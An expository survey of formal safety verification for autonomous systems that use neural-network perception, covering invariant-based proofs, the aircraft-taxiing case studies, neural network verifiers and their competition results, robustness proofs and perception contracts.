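# Formal safety verification for systems that rely on learned perception and learned features

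## What a safety proof assumes about the world

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers have applied it to operating-system kernels, cryptographic protocols and drone control programs. It is appealing for machines that can injure people because a proof covers every situation in its mathematical model, whereas testing covers only the situations that the testers thought of and had time to run.

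A safety proof therefore depends on the model it uses. Engineers can describe the motion of a car, or the logic of a braking program, in a few equations. A car that steers by camera also contains a neural network that takes images as input. The network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody can write down which images a camera will deliver on a given road in a given light. Research on the verification of learned perception is mostly about how to get a guarantee without that description, or whether one is possible.

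### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a specification Φ, which is a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The output is yes or no, depending on whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the output is no, most tools also return a counterexample, a step-by-step run of the model that ends in a violation of Φ, which an engineer can replay to see what went wrong. If the output is yes, some tools also return a proof or certificate.

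In older uses of the method, the environment model E gives little trouble. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a concurrent program that uses locks, where Φ is the property that the program never deadlocks (its parts never get stuck waiting for one another). Device drivers, which Seshia and colleagues count among the success stories, interact with the outside world through a well-defined interface. When engineers cannot say what the environment will do, they let E do anything within stated limits. The analysis then uses a sound over-approximation, which is a computed set that contains every behaviour that can occur in the model and perhaps some that cannot. If the tool finds no violation in this set, the property holds for the model, but a violation it does find may be a false alarm because the behaviour may be one that cannot occur.

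### A car and a stop sign

A small example from Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, has all of these parts. A car drives towards a stop sign at speed v, with a distance d still to go. Its brakes can slow it at rate b and its engine can speed it up at rate at most A. The control program makes a new decision at least once every ε seconds. It may always brake. It may accelerate only if

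2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

Φ says that the car never passes the sign, however many decisions the program makes and however much time goes by.

For a car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the right-hand side is 100 + 7 × 2.02 = 114.14, so the car may accelerate only if d is at least 11.41 m. This is the distance the car needs if it accelerates now and brakes at the next opportunity, 0.1 s later. In that time it covers 1.01 m and reaches 10.2 m/s, and it then needs 10.40 m to stop. Braking immediately would take 10 m.

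The proof relies on the inequality v² ≤ 2bd, which means that the car can still stop in time. Suppose it holds at some moment. If the car brakes, both sides fall by 2b for every metre travelled, so the inequality continues to hold. If the car accelerates, the condition above ensures that the inequality will hold at the next decision. By induction, it holds after any number of rounds of the control loop. Since v² is never negative, d is never negative either, so the car never passes the sign.

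The states that satisfy v² ≤ 2bd form an invariant set, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. A state consists of the physical quantities used to define safety, which here are speed and distance. Invariant sets allow a finite argument to prove that a system stays safe for an unlimited time. A theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, which Fulton and colleagues use, can check every step of the argument.

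The proof assumes that the control program has the true value of d. As Fulton and colleagues point out, a real car does not receive the position of the sign as an input and must estimate the distance from video, radar or laser returns. Suppose the true distance is 10.5 m and the perception module, the learned network that turns a sensor reading into an estimate of the state, returns 12 m. The condition holds for 12, so the car accelerates for a tenth of a second. It is now 9.49 m from the sign at 10.2 m/s and needs 10.40 m to stop. Even if every later estimate is perfect and the car brakes at once, it crosses the line at about 3 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a car whose program receives the true d.

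### Three assumptions, and two inputs that nobody can write down

Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions behind proofs of this kind that fail for real autonomous systems. The most important for perception is that a symbolic representation of the world, with the positions of all relevant objects at least to within some error bound, is available from the start. The missing distance is a case where this assumption fails. Their partial remedy, an algorithm called FOSSIL, found safety-relevant objects in frames of the Atari game Road Runner by matching them against stored templates, then applied a proved safety condition to their positions. They state that FOSSIL offers no way to ensure that the matching, or any other vision system, gets the positions right.

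A safety proof also assumes that the designer has a model of how every agent makes its decisions. For example, the driver ahead may brake, swerve or reverse. The model can leave open which of these the driver will choose, but it has to include them all, because the proof doesn't cover actions that the model omits.

The remaining assumption is that the equations of motion are accurate, since the condition for acceleration comes from solving them. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the model's 5, a car that accelerates at exactly 11.41 m from the sign will overshoot it by 2.6 m even if its perception is perfect. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) likewise guarantee that a controller that learns by trial and error will stay out of unsafe states as long as the differential equations are accurate. Errors in the physics at least affect quantities that a vehicle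 can compare with its predictions as it drives, which is why several proposals check such assumptions at run time. For perception, however, Fulton and Platzer wrote that formally stating what it means for an algorithm to be correct "remains an open problem".

Seshia and colleagues reach the same conclusion by examining the verifier's inputs. Of the five challenges they describe, two bear most directly on perception, and these concern E and Φ. They argue that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the environment variables a model should contain, let alone how they can behave. Over-approximating the environment, the usual way to handle such gaps in knowledge, works badly here. If the model lets other cars do almost anything, almost any driving policy will crash in some run of the model, and engineers will get too many false alarms.

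The specification Φ presents a different problem. For a module that distinguishes people from other objects in a picture, it would have to state, for every possible array of pixels, whether the array shows a person. Networks are trained for this task because no one can write such a specification. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose leaving the network without an exact specification and specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves" is precise and does not mention any learned component.

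Most later work has reasonably accepted this advice, because people care about distance from other objects, and a detector's accuracy matters only as a means to it. Φ is now easy to write, but a proof of it must still account for the network, because the network's output determines when the car brakes. The difficulty is now in modeling S and E.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

One test problem appears often in this literature. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) used the flight simulator X-Plane 11 to simulate a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s along a runway at Grant County International Airport. A camera on the right wing takes one picture a second. A short program crops each picture and reduces it to 8 × 16 grey pixels, and a small neural network estimates where the aircraft is from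 these 128 numbers.

The version with the cleanest equations comes from Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The state is a pair (p, θ), where p is the distance from the centreline in metres, positive on one side and negative on the other, and θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and the direction of the runway. The steering law is

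φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

with φ the steering angle in degrees (no relation of the property Φ). Over a time step Δt the aircraft moves according to

p′ = p + vΔt sin θ and θ′ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is 5 m/s and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 m. The edges of the runway lie 10 m to either side, so the property that the aircraft never leaves the runway is |p| ≤ 10 at every step.

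Suppose for now that the steering law receives the true p and θ. An aircraft 4 m off the centreline and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of −2.96°. With one decision a second, its heading turns about 3° towards the centreline, and in the following second it moves about 26 cm closer. To prove the property for all starting points, an analyst computes the reachable set, which is all the states that the closed loop can enter from a given set of starting states. The closed loop is the repeating cycle of sensing, estimating, acting and physical change, treated as one system. The property holds if no reachable state has |p| above 10.

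Tools can rarely compute reachable sets exactly, so they work with boxes. For example, if p is between 4.0 and 4.2 m and θ is between 0 and 0.5°, the steering angle lies between −3.33° and −2.96°. Adding the extremes of heading and steering separately puts the next heading between −3.33° and −2.46°. The headings that can actually occur run only from −3.11° to −2.68°, because the smallest correction occurs at θ = 0 and the largest heading is θ = 0.5°, so the two can't occur together. The box is a sound over-approximation, since it contains every heading that can occur as well as some that can't. Katz and colleagues build their analysis on steps like this one. They call a starting region "inconclusive" if the enlarged set computed from it touches the edge of the runway, since the dangerous states may come only from the over-approximation. When a further step leaves the computed set unchanged,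 the analyst has an invariant set.

None of this is hard, and with only two state variables it takes little computation. But the steering law receives the network's estimates of p and θ, not their true values.

### The part without a model

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop in one line:

x′ = f(x, g(h(x, e))).

For the aircraft, x is the state (p, θ), x′ is the state one step later, f is the equations of motion, and g is the steering law. The letter e stands for the environmental conditions, such as light, weather and scenery. The function h has two stages. The sensor map takes the state and the conditions to an image, and the perception module takes the image to an estimate. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) separates these stages in a lane-keeping example.

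f and g have formulas, and Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, judge that existing methods can cope with such components even when they are complex. The perception module is also an explicit formula, and anyone with its weights can compute its output exactly for any image. Large networks are too big for exact analysis, which they consider a severe obstacle, but the network in Julian and colleagues' taxiing system has only 32 hidden units. The sensor map has no formula. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), on automated landing, lists lighting direction, lens flare and albedo (how much light a surface reflects) among the factors besides camera position that affect a camera image. Because h begins with the sensor map, h as a whole has no usable model.

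The crudest sound over-approximation of the camera allows every image in every state. With 256 shades of grey, 128 pixels make 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Under this model, an aircraft at the right-hand edge of the runway may receive a picture taken at the left-hand edge and steer off the runway, so the property fails because of an image that a real camera would not produce in that position. A useful E would have to admit only the images that can occur in each state. As Katz and colleagues put it, one would need to define all the images in pixel space that look like a runway.

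Miao and colleagues call a set of states R control invariant if every state in R is safe and, from each one, some available command keeps the system in R. For the car at the stop sign, v² ≤ 2bd defines such a set, because braking is always available. They then assume that, with a perfect observer h*, the controller always chooses a command that keeps the system in R, which a designer can often prove. When the real observer h replaces h*, such commands still exist, but the controller is no longer guaranteed to choose one.

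A study of Boeing's own taxiing system shows how far apart h and h* can be in practice. The system is built around TaxiNet, a larger network with the same two outputs, offset and heading. (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives it 24 layers, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) still uses it as a case study.) In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran the system more than 4,000 times in the X-Plane simulator, randomly varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, which was up to 8 m off the centreline. The aircraft was supposed to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway altogether. When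 the team repeated the failing cases with the true offset and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the specification every time. The test covered only a sample of simulated runs, but it is strong evidence that the fault lies in h.

Julian and colleagues had reported 400 random runs of their smaller system in which, after 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off centre. The two results are compatible because those runs used a different network and began within 5 m of the centreline, between nine in the morning and three in the afternoon. Together, the results show how much a safety claim depends on the assumed range of e.

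That range is hard to choose well. Miao and colleagues assume that domain experts can name the dominant factors. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet did poorly at two or three in the afternoon under a clear sky, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. They compared images from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it as the day went on. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations in performance disappeared. The search found the problem because time of day and cloud cover were on the team's list of conditions. It is less clear that an expert would have listed the aircraft's own shadow as a dominant factor.

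Safety depends on the pattern of the network's errors as well as their size. If the network always reads the heading 5° too high, the aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero, which by the steering law is about 3 m to one side of the centreline (5 × 0.44 / 0.74). It stays on the runway but permanently violates Boeing's 1.5 m requirement. An error of the same size that changed sign at every step would largely cancel out. The network's average accuracy over a set of test images is therefore little evidence of whether the closed loop is safe.

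### State variables and learned features

A state variable has a fixed physical meaning. If p = 4, the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline, and anyone can check this with a tape measure. A learned feature, by contrast, is a number that a network computes on the way to its output, and training determines its role. The last hidden layer of Julian and colleagues' network holds eight such numbers, each a weighted sum of earlier ones with negative results set to zero. Nobody decided what the fifth should represent. It may track the brightness of one edge line, or a mixture of offset and heading that has no name. If the team retrained the network from different random starting weights, the fifth number would probably respond to something else.

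The network's two outputs lie somewhere in between. They are trained to match the true p and θ, so they have an intended meaning, but nothing guarantees that they match. At the far end are two of the inputs to Katz and colleagues' camera surrogate, a network that generates runway images for verification. These inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, added to the state to account for things such as how the centreline dashes appear in the frame, but training determined which value corresponds to which view.

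Unlike |p| ≤ 10, which is a statement about an aircraft and a runway, an inequality about a learned feature describes only the inside of a network until somebody establishes how the feature varies with the world. If a system's entire internal state consists of learned features, it has no variable such as p in which to state the property to be proved.

Researchers seek safety guarantees in different ways. Some prove properties of the network alone. Others keep the hand-written equations and bound the perception errors (a perception contract), use measured error rates instead of worst-case bounds, or replace the camera with a model. Still others verify inside a state space that a network has learned, or write the safety property in learned concepts. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme requires an explicit mathematical model of the world for AI systems in general, but its critics argue that no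 proof can close the gap between such a model and the world.

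## Proving properties of the neural network alone

The network is the only part of a perception system that engineers know completely, so a claim about its outputs is purely mathematical. In principle, a computer can prove or disprove the claim without any model of cameras, weather or runways, and the result holds regardless of where the inputs come from.

The problem has a standard form. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, prove that

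for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, returns "true", "false" or "unknown". With "false", it usually returns a counterexample, here an input in X whose output lies outside Y. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the result is "true", and complete if the result is "true" whenever the property holds.

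The approach works best when the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the encounter, so X can be a range of encounters and Y the advice acceptable in them. In 2017, researchers checked ten such properties with an early tool called Reluplex. Single checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now answered all 186 questions of this kind, under a limit of 116 seconds per question.

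Verifiers can also check invariant sets. Each network in the competition benchmark cersyve combines a control policy, the system's dynamics and a learned safety certificate, and the verifier checks whether the certificate describes an invariant set. Three tools settled all twelve cases. But X in these problems is a set of states with two to six variables, whereas for a camera it has to be a set of images.

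### Two neurons by hand

Most of these tools handle networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off (output 0) or on (output z). Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2, two neurons

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1),

and the output y = h₁ − h₂. Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 2.1.

An exact method goes through the cases. If both neurons are off, y is 0. If only the first is on, x lies between −1 and 1 and y = x + 1, which is at most 2. If both are on, y is exactly 2. The second can't be on while the first is off, because x would have to be above 1 and below −1. No case violates the property, so it holds.

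SMT solvers, which decide logical formulas that contain arithmetic, automate this kind of reasoning, and Reluplex was one of them. Mixed-integer programming does the same job with a switch a for each neuron, which must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron z lies between −1 and 3, and the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 3a, h ≤ z + 1 − a.

Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and setting a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver then finds that the largest y over all values of x and both switches is 2. Many switches make this search hard. Even the 32 hidden units of Julian and colleagues' taxiing network allow up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of on and off. Solvers usually rule out most combinations early, but they are not guaranteed to.

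Bound propagation avoids splitting into cases. The version that needs the least computation calculates an interval for each neuron from the intervals of its inputs. Since x + 1 lies in [−1, 3], h₁ lies in [0, 3], and since x − 1 lies in [−3, 1], h₂ lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting gives y in [−1, 3]. This bound is sound but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.1. y = 3 would require both h₁ = 3, which happens only at x = 2, and h₂ = 0, which happens only when x ≤ 1. The bound is loose because the subtraction uses only the two intervals, which do not encode that both neurons depend on the same x.

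Linear relaxation keeps x in the bounds. Over the range in question, the graph of h₁ never rises above the straight line between its endpoints, so h₁ ≤ ¾(x + 2). A ReLU is also never less than its input multiplied by any number between 0 and 1, so h₂ ≥ ¾(x − 1). Subtract, and x cancels:

y ≤ ¾(x + 2) − ¾(x − 1) = 2.25.

That bound is much better than 3, though still above the true maximum of 2. The remaining gap comes from the straight line, which has the value 0.75 at x = −1, where the neuron's output is 0. Changing the slope of the lower bound from ¾ to 0 or 1 would raise the bound on the maximum back to 3. The method α-CROWN therefore adjusts such slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as it can.

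Since 2.25 exceeds 2.1, the answer so far is "unknown". Branch and bound splits the problem at one neuron and bounds each half separately. If the first neuron is off, x is at most −1, the second is off as well, and y = 0. If it is on, h₁ is exactly x + 1 and h₂ is at least x − 1, so y ≤ 2. Both halves satisfy the property, so the proof is finished after one split. In a larger network each half may need splitting again, and the number of pieces can double with every round. The best tools in the 2026 competition all combine branch and bound with linear bounds, and they process many pieces in parallel on graphics processors.

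When a proof fails, the same kind of bounds can be computed backwards from the output. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes methods that compute a region of inputs guaranteed to satisfy the property, and so estimate what share of X is safe. Exact versions again take time exponential in the number of neurons that can be on or off for inputs in X.

### Why no tool is fast on every network

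The exponential running time is probably unavoidable in the worst case. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts that the Reluplex paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by a reduction from 3-SAT. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". No known method avoids exponential time on the hardest lists.

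In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) gives a compact reduction from 3-SAT to neural network verification. Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes four ReLUs. For m clauses, the network's largest possible output is m/3 if some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause, and at least 1/3 lower otherwise. A verifier that could always determine this maximum quickly could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Soltanalian also shows that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, these networks stay hard to verify when small random noise disturbs every weight, so the difficulty does not depend on exact weights. The theorem concerns networks that an adversary designs, and it does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify.

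Some cases are easier, but they don't help much with images. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, found an algorithm for shallow networks whose running time grows polynomially with the number of neurons. Yet *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output. The two results are compatible because Ferlez and Shoukry hold everything except the number of neurons fixed, including the number of inputs, and an image has hundreds or thousands of inputs. Deep networks are hard to verify even with few inputs. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), the problem is NP-complete with one input and layers four neurons wide.

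### Robustness around one photograph

For image networks, researchers usually let X be a small neighbourhood of one photograph. Local robustness means the network gives the same label to every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a chosen amount ε. To prove it, a verifier computes a lower bound on the gap between the original label's score and each other label's score. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the network is locally robust if these bounds are all positive.

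Robustness is worth proving because testing can't exclude failures like the one Kwiatkowska shows, in which a network classified a red traffic light as green after one pixel changed. The set of images close to a given input is far too large to search. If each of the 128 pixels in a taxiing image may change by up to two grey levels in either direction, there are 5¹²⁸ possible images, or about 3 × 10⁸⁹. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) adds that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, since the property covers inputs that are in no dataset.

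The competition best shows how far the tools have come. Its main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions in 2026, up from the 16 benchmarks that *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports for the year before. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. That percentage slightly overstates the tools' ability, because 1,080 of the questions concern tiny sentence classifiers, and without them it is 91%. The table gives the winner's results on seven benchmarks, based on figures from Ladner and colleagues.

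| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
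| VGGNet-16 (full-size photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size is not the only factor that affects whether a network can be verified. The verifier resolved all 18 questions about a network with 138 million parameters, partly because some of them let only a single pixel vary, but left 77 open for transformers less than a thousandth of that size. No tool proved any robustness property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1. In an object-detection benchmark, 66 of 72 properties were proved, but its proposers had replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network and used images of 52 × 52 pixels.

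These shares also depend on how the proposers chose the questions. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that a simple verifier could handle. In a fuller test, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, with up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per classifier. About 5% of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. The most accurate classifier for ε = 2/255 labelled 85.4% of its CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but a narrower one had more images that were both correctly labelled and provably robust (66.0% against 60.3%). For ε = 8/255, the highest such share was 35.5%.

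A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, 77 more than the winner's result in the table. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had removed almost every image for which an attack could find one. They warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may well be right, but its score is weak evidence of that, especially as the tool gave ten wrong or invalid answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check.

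Even a correct proof may not cover the network that runs on the vehicle, because verifiers analyse a model of that network that uses real numbers, whereas computers round. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, and in double precision it is 1. The order of additions also changes results, and it can vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in a particular computing environment, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An accidental failure of this size seems much less likely than a deliberate one.

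### Why robustness is not safety

Local robustness does not require the original label to be right. A network that labels every image "clear road" passes every robustness test. A taxiing network that always estimates the heading 5° too high, and therefore keeps the aircraft off the centreline, also passes. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images the network labels correctly, but a person must have labelled each image, and the result covers only those images and their neighbourhoods.

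A proof around one photograph also gives no information about other photographs of the same scene. If the aircraft moves half a metre sideways, the painted lines shift in the frame, and pixels along their edges change from asphalt grey to nearly white, which is far more than two grey levels. The shadow that misled Boeing's taxiing system also changed pixels by far more than two grey levels over an afternoon, so a proof around the morning picture would not cover the afternoon picture.

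In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, guidance on autonomous vehicles, Khlaaf and Ryan object that the neighbourhoods used in robustness proofs are arbitrary and that nobody can list all the points around which the classifier ought to be constant. They find it "unclear what assurances, if any" the analysis provides. That goes too far, since a proof does exclude a class of tiny disturbances that testing would miss. But their criticism is fair when robustness is used as evidence that a vehicle is safe, because the designer wants a guarantee for every image of a runway that the camera may deliver, and nobody has defined that set.

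### Larger sets of images

Several researchers have tried to make X larger and more like the variation that occurs in practice, for example by building it from data. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a method that groups labelled examples into clusters with a single label each, then verifies a region around the centre of each cluster. These regions should be larger than neighbourhoods of single inputs, and a vehicle could check at run time whether a new input falls inside one. The method assumes that every input between examples with the same label should also have that label, and it offers no guarantee for inputs outside the regions.

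A uniform change in brightness is easy to express exactly. Adding the same amount b to every pixel turns the photograph x* into x* + b, so an extra layer in front of the network can take b as its only input. X is then an interval, say from −50 to 50 grey levels, and the proof covers much larger changes than a proof over a pixel neighbourhood could. It does not cover shadows that darken only part of the picture.

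Rotation is harder because each pixel of the rotated image blends several original pixels in proportions that depend on the angle. A verifier can divide the range of angles into small intervals and bound every pixel's value within each one. Rotating the image models a camera that rolls about its line of sight, provided somebody also specifies what appears at the corners. An aircraft's sideways motion needs a different model, because nearby objects shift further in the image than distant ones.

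Proofs about real camera movement require the shape of the scene. The MetaRoom benchmark uses dense three-dimensional scans of indoor spaces to project images from slightly different camera positions, and bounds each pixel by the lowest and highest value it takes across those images. A verifier must then prove that the network's label stays the same for every image within those bounds. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 cases, 93 of them with proofs. However, the movements are tiny, typically a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025° in either direction. At that size, covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 separate proofs, and each would hold only for the scene as the scan recorded it.

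When no formula describes the change, a network can learn it from examples. In a benchmark on handwritten digits, a generator takes a digit and a few numbers that describe a shear, and produces the distorted image. X is a small ball of those numbers, and the verifier analyses the generator and classifier as one network. Six tools answered all 72 questions. The proof covers exactly the distortions that the generator produces, so somebody must still show that these include the distortions that occur in practice. A generator that takes a vehicle's position as input can model the camera in the same way, which lets a verifier check perception and control together.

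Kwiatkowska lists replacing pixel-based perturbations with semantic methods among the field's main unsolved challenges. The larger sets are steps toward this, but defining each one again requires some description of the world, whether a rule for how light behaves, a scan of a room, or a generator trained on examples.

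## Bounding perception errors and keeping the hand-written model

A proof about a set of images requires defining that set. In many vehicles, the controller uses only the perception module's estimates, so engineers can instead state a bound on the error in those estimates and do the rest of the analysis with the hand-written equations of motion.

Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the work of Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, compares this to driving with a bad speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph, a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 mph below the limit never speeds, even without knowing why it is wrong.

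The approach is appealing because perception only has to be accurate enough to keep the vehicle safe. Once the perception error is bounded, a camera and its neural network can be treated as a noisy sensor, and control engineers have spent decades proving that systems with noisy sensors stay safe. Mitra and colleagues regard this as the main benefit. The size of the network also does not matter, because the method only has to run the network and compare its output with the truth. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, add that an analysis of the whole loop can tolerate more errors than an analysis of the network alone, because natural signals change smoothly and a vehicle can stay safe despite an occasional wrong estimate.

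### The two conditions of a perception contract

A perception contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates that the perception module may return in that state. In the version that Miao and colleagues use, R is an invariant set, E′ is a range of environmental conditions, and M has to satisfy two conditions:

conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every e in E′;

correctness: f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R for every x in R.

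Conformance means that the real camera and network stay within the contract. Correctness means that the next state is in R no matter which estimate allowed by the contract the controller receives. If both hold, a system that starts in R never leaves it, by the same induction as in the stop-sign proof.

A useful contract must let M(x) contain enough estimates for a real network to conform, but few enough for the controller to be proved correct. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but correctness fails because the controller may receive arbitrarily wrong estimates. If M(x) contains only the true value, correctness reduces to the usual proof for perfect perception, but no real network conforms.

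In the stop-sign example, allowing for perception error can make the car stop accelerating earlier than necessary. With the true distance, a car at 10 m/s could accelerate only if it was at least 11.41 m from the sign. If the network's estimate may be off by up to 2 m, M(d) runs from d − 2 to d + 2. An estimate that is 2 m too long is the dangerous case, so to keep the proof, the designer raises the threshold to an estimated distance of 13.41 m, which guarantees a true distance of at least 11.41 m. If the error is instead at most 10% of the true distance, M(d) runs from 0.9d to 1.1d, and the threshold rises to only 1.1 times the original, or 12.56 m.

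The 10% contract permits larger errors than the 2 m contract at any distance beyond 20 m, yet it restricts the car less, because it allows only small errors when the car is about to need its brakes and the larger errors it allows farther away do no harm. The difference is larger at low speed. At 2 m/s, a car with perfect perception could accelerate from as close as 0.69 m. The 10% contract raises this minimum distance to 0.76 m and the 2 m contract raises it to 2.69 m, so under the 2 m contract a car creeping up to the line would have to stop well short of it.

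A uniform bound also has to cover the worst error anywhere in its range. If a network with 10% errors starts tracking the sign at 50 m, a uniform contract must allow 5 m of error, and the threshold at 10 m/s becomes 16.41 m. Mitra and colleagues say that uniform bounds work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive as conditions vary. Most contracts in this literature therefore vary with the state.

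### Fitting a contract to a lane-keeping network

Nobody knows in advance how a network's errors vary, so researchers fit M to data. Hsieh and colleagues did this for a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, driving at 2.8 m/s in a lane 4 m wide. LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, takes 512 × 256 pixel images, and further processing turns its output into estimates of the vehicle's offset from the lane centre and its heading relative to the lane. A standard steering law uses these estimates ten times a second.

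For the invariant, they required that the tracking error, defined as the length of the vector (true offset, true heading), never increase from one step to the next. They then divided the states within 1.2 m of the lane's centre and 15° of its direction into a grid of 40, 80 or 160 cells, and built the contract cell by cell in two stages.

Each set of permitted estimates is a ball centred on the estimate that the network typically returns for a given true state in the cell, as calculated by a linear regression on labelled images. If LaneNet tends to place the vehicle too far left in some cell, the centre moves left as well. An optimisation program then finds the estimate closest to this centre that would make the controller break the invariant from some state in the cell, and the radius is set just below that distance. The contract is therefore correct by construction, and as large as a ball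 around that centre can be. As a further check, the team inserted the contract into C code for the controller and the vehicle's motion, and CBMC, a program that verifies C code, confirmed the invariant. The finest grid took about 20 minutes to compute.

Since the contract's radius comes from the safety requirement, some of the network's estimates may fall outside the contract. Hsieh and colleagues measured the share that fell inside, which they call the contract's precision. They used at least 300 images per cell, showing roads with two, four and six lanes in daylight and at dawn. With 300 images, the true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 90% confidence. On the finest grid, several cells had a precision above 90%. Restricting the test to two-lane roads raised precision because the estimates varied less.

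Precision was close to zero near the centre of the lane, where the vehicle is safest. If the tracking error is almost zero, only an almost perfect estimate keeps it from growing, so almost no estimates satisfy the contract. The invariant is stricter than safety requires. When the team required only that the tracking error stay below a fixed limit of 1.27, the low-precision cells in the middle of the grid disappeared. Others remained in two corners of the grid, where the vehicle is in real danger because it is far from the centre and pointing further away. A second case study, of a robot that drives between rows of crops 76 cm apart, gave nearly the same pattern with a different network and different equations of motion.

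In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) studied the same two vehicles but looked for a contract that contains every harmless estimate in the training data for a region and is also correct. A ball is too simple a shape for this, so they used decision trees, which can combine many inequalities about true and estimated values.

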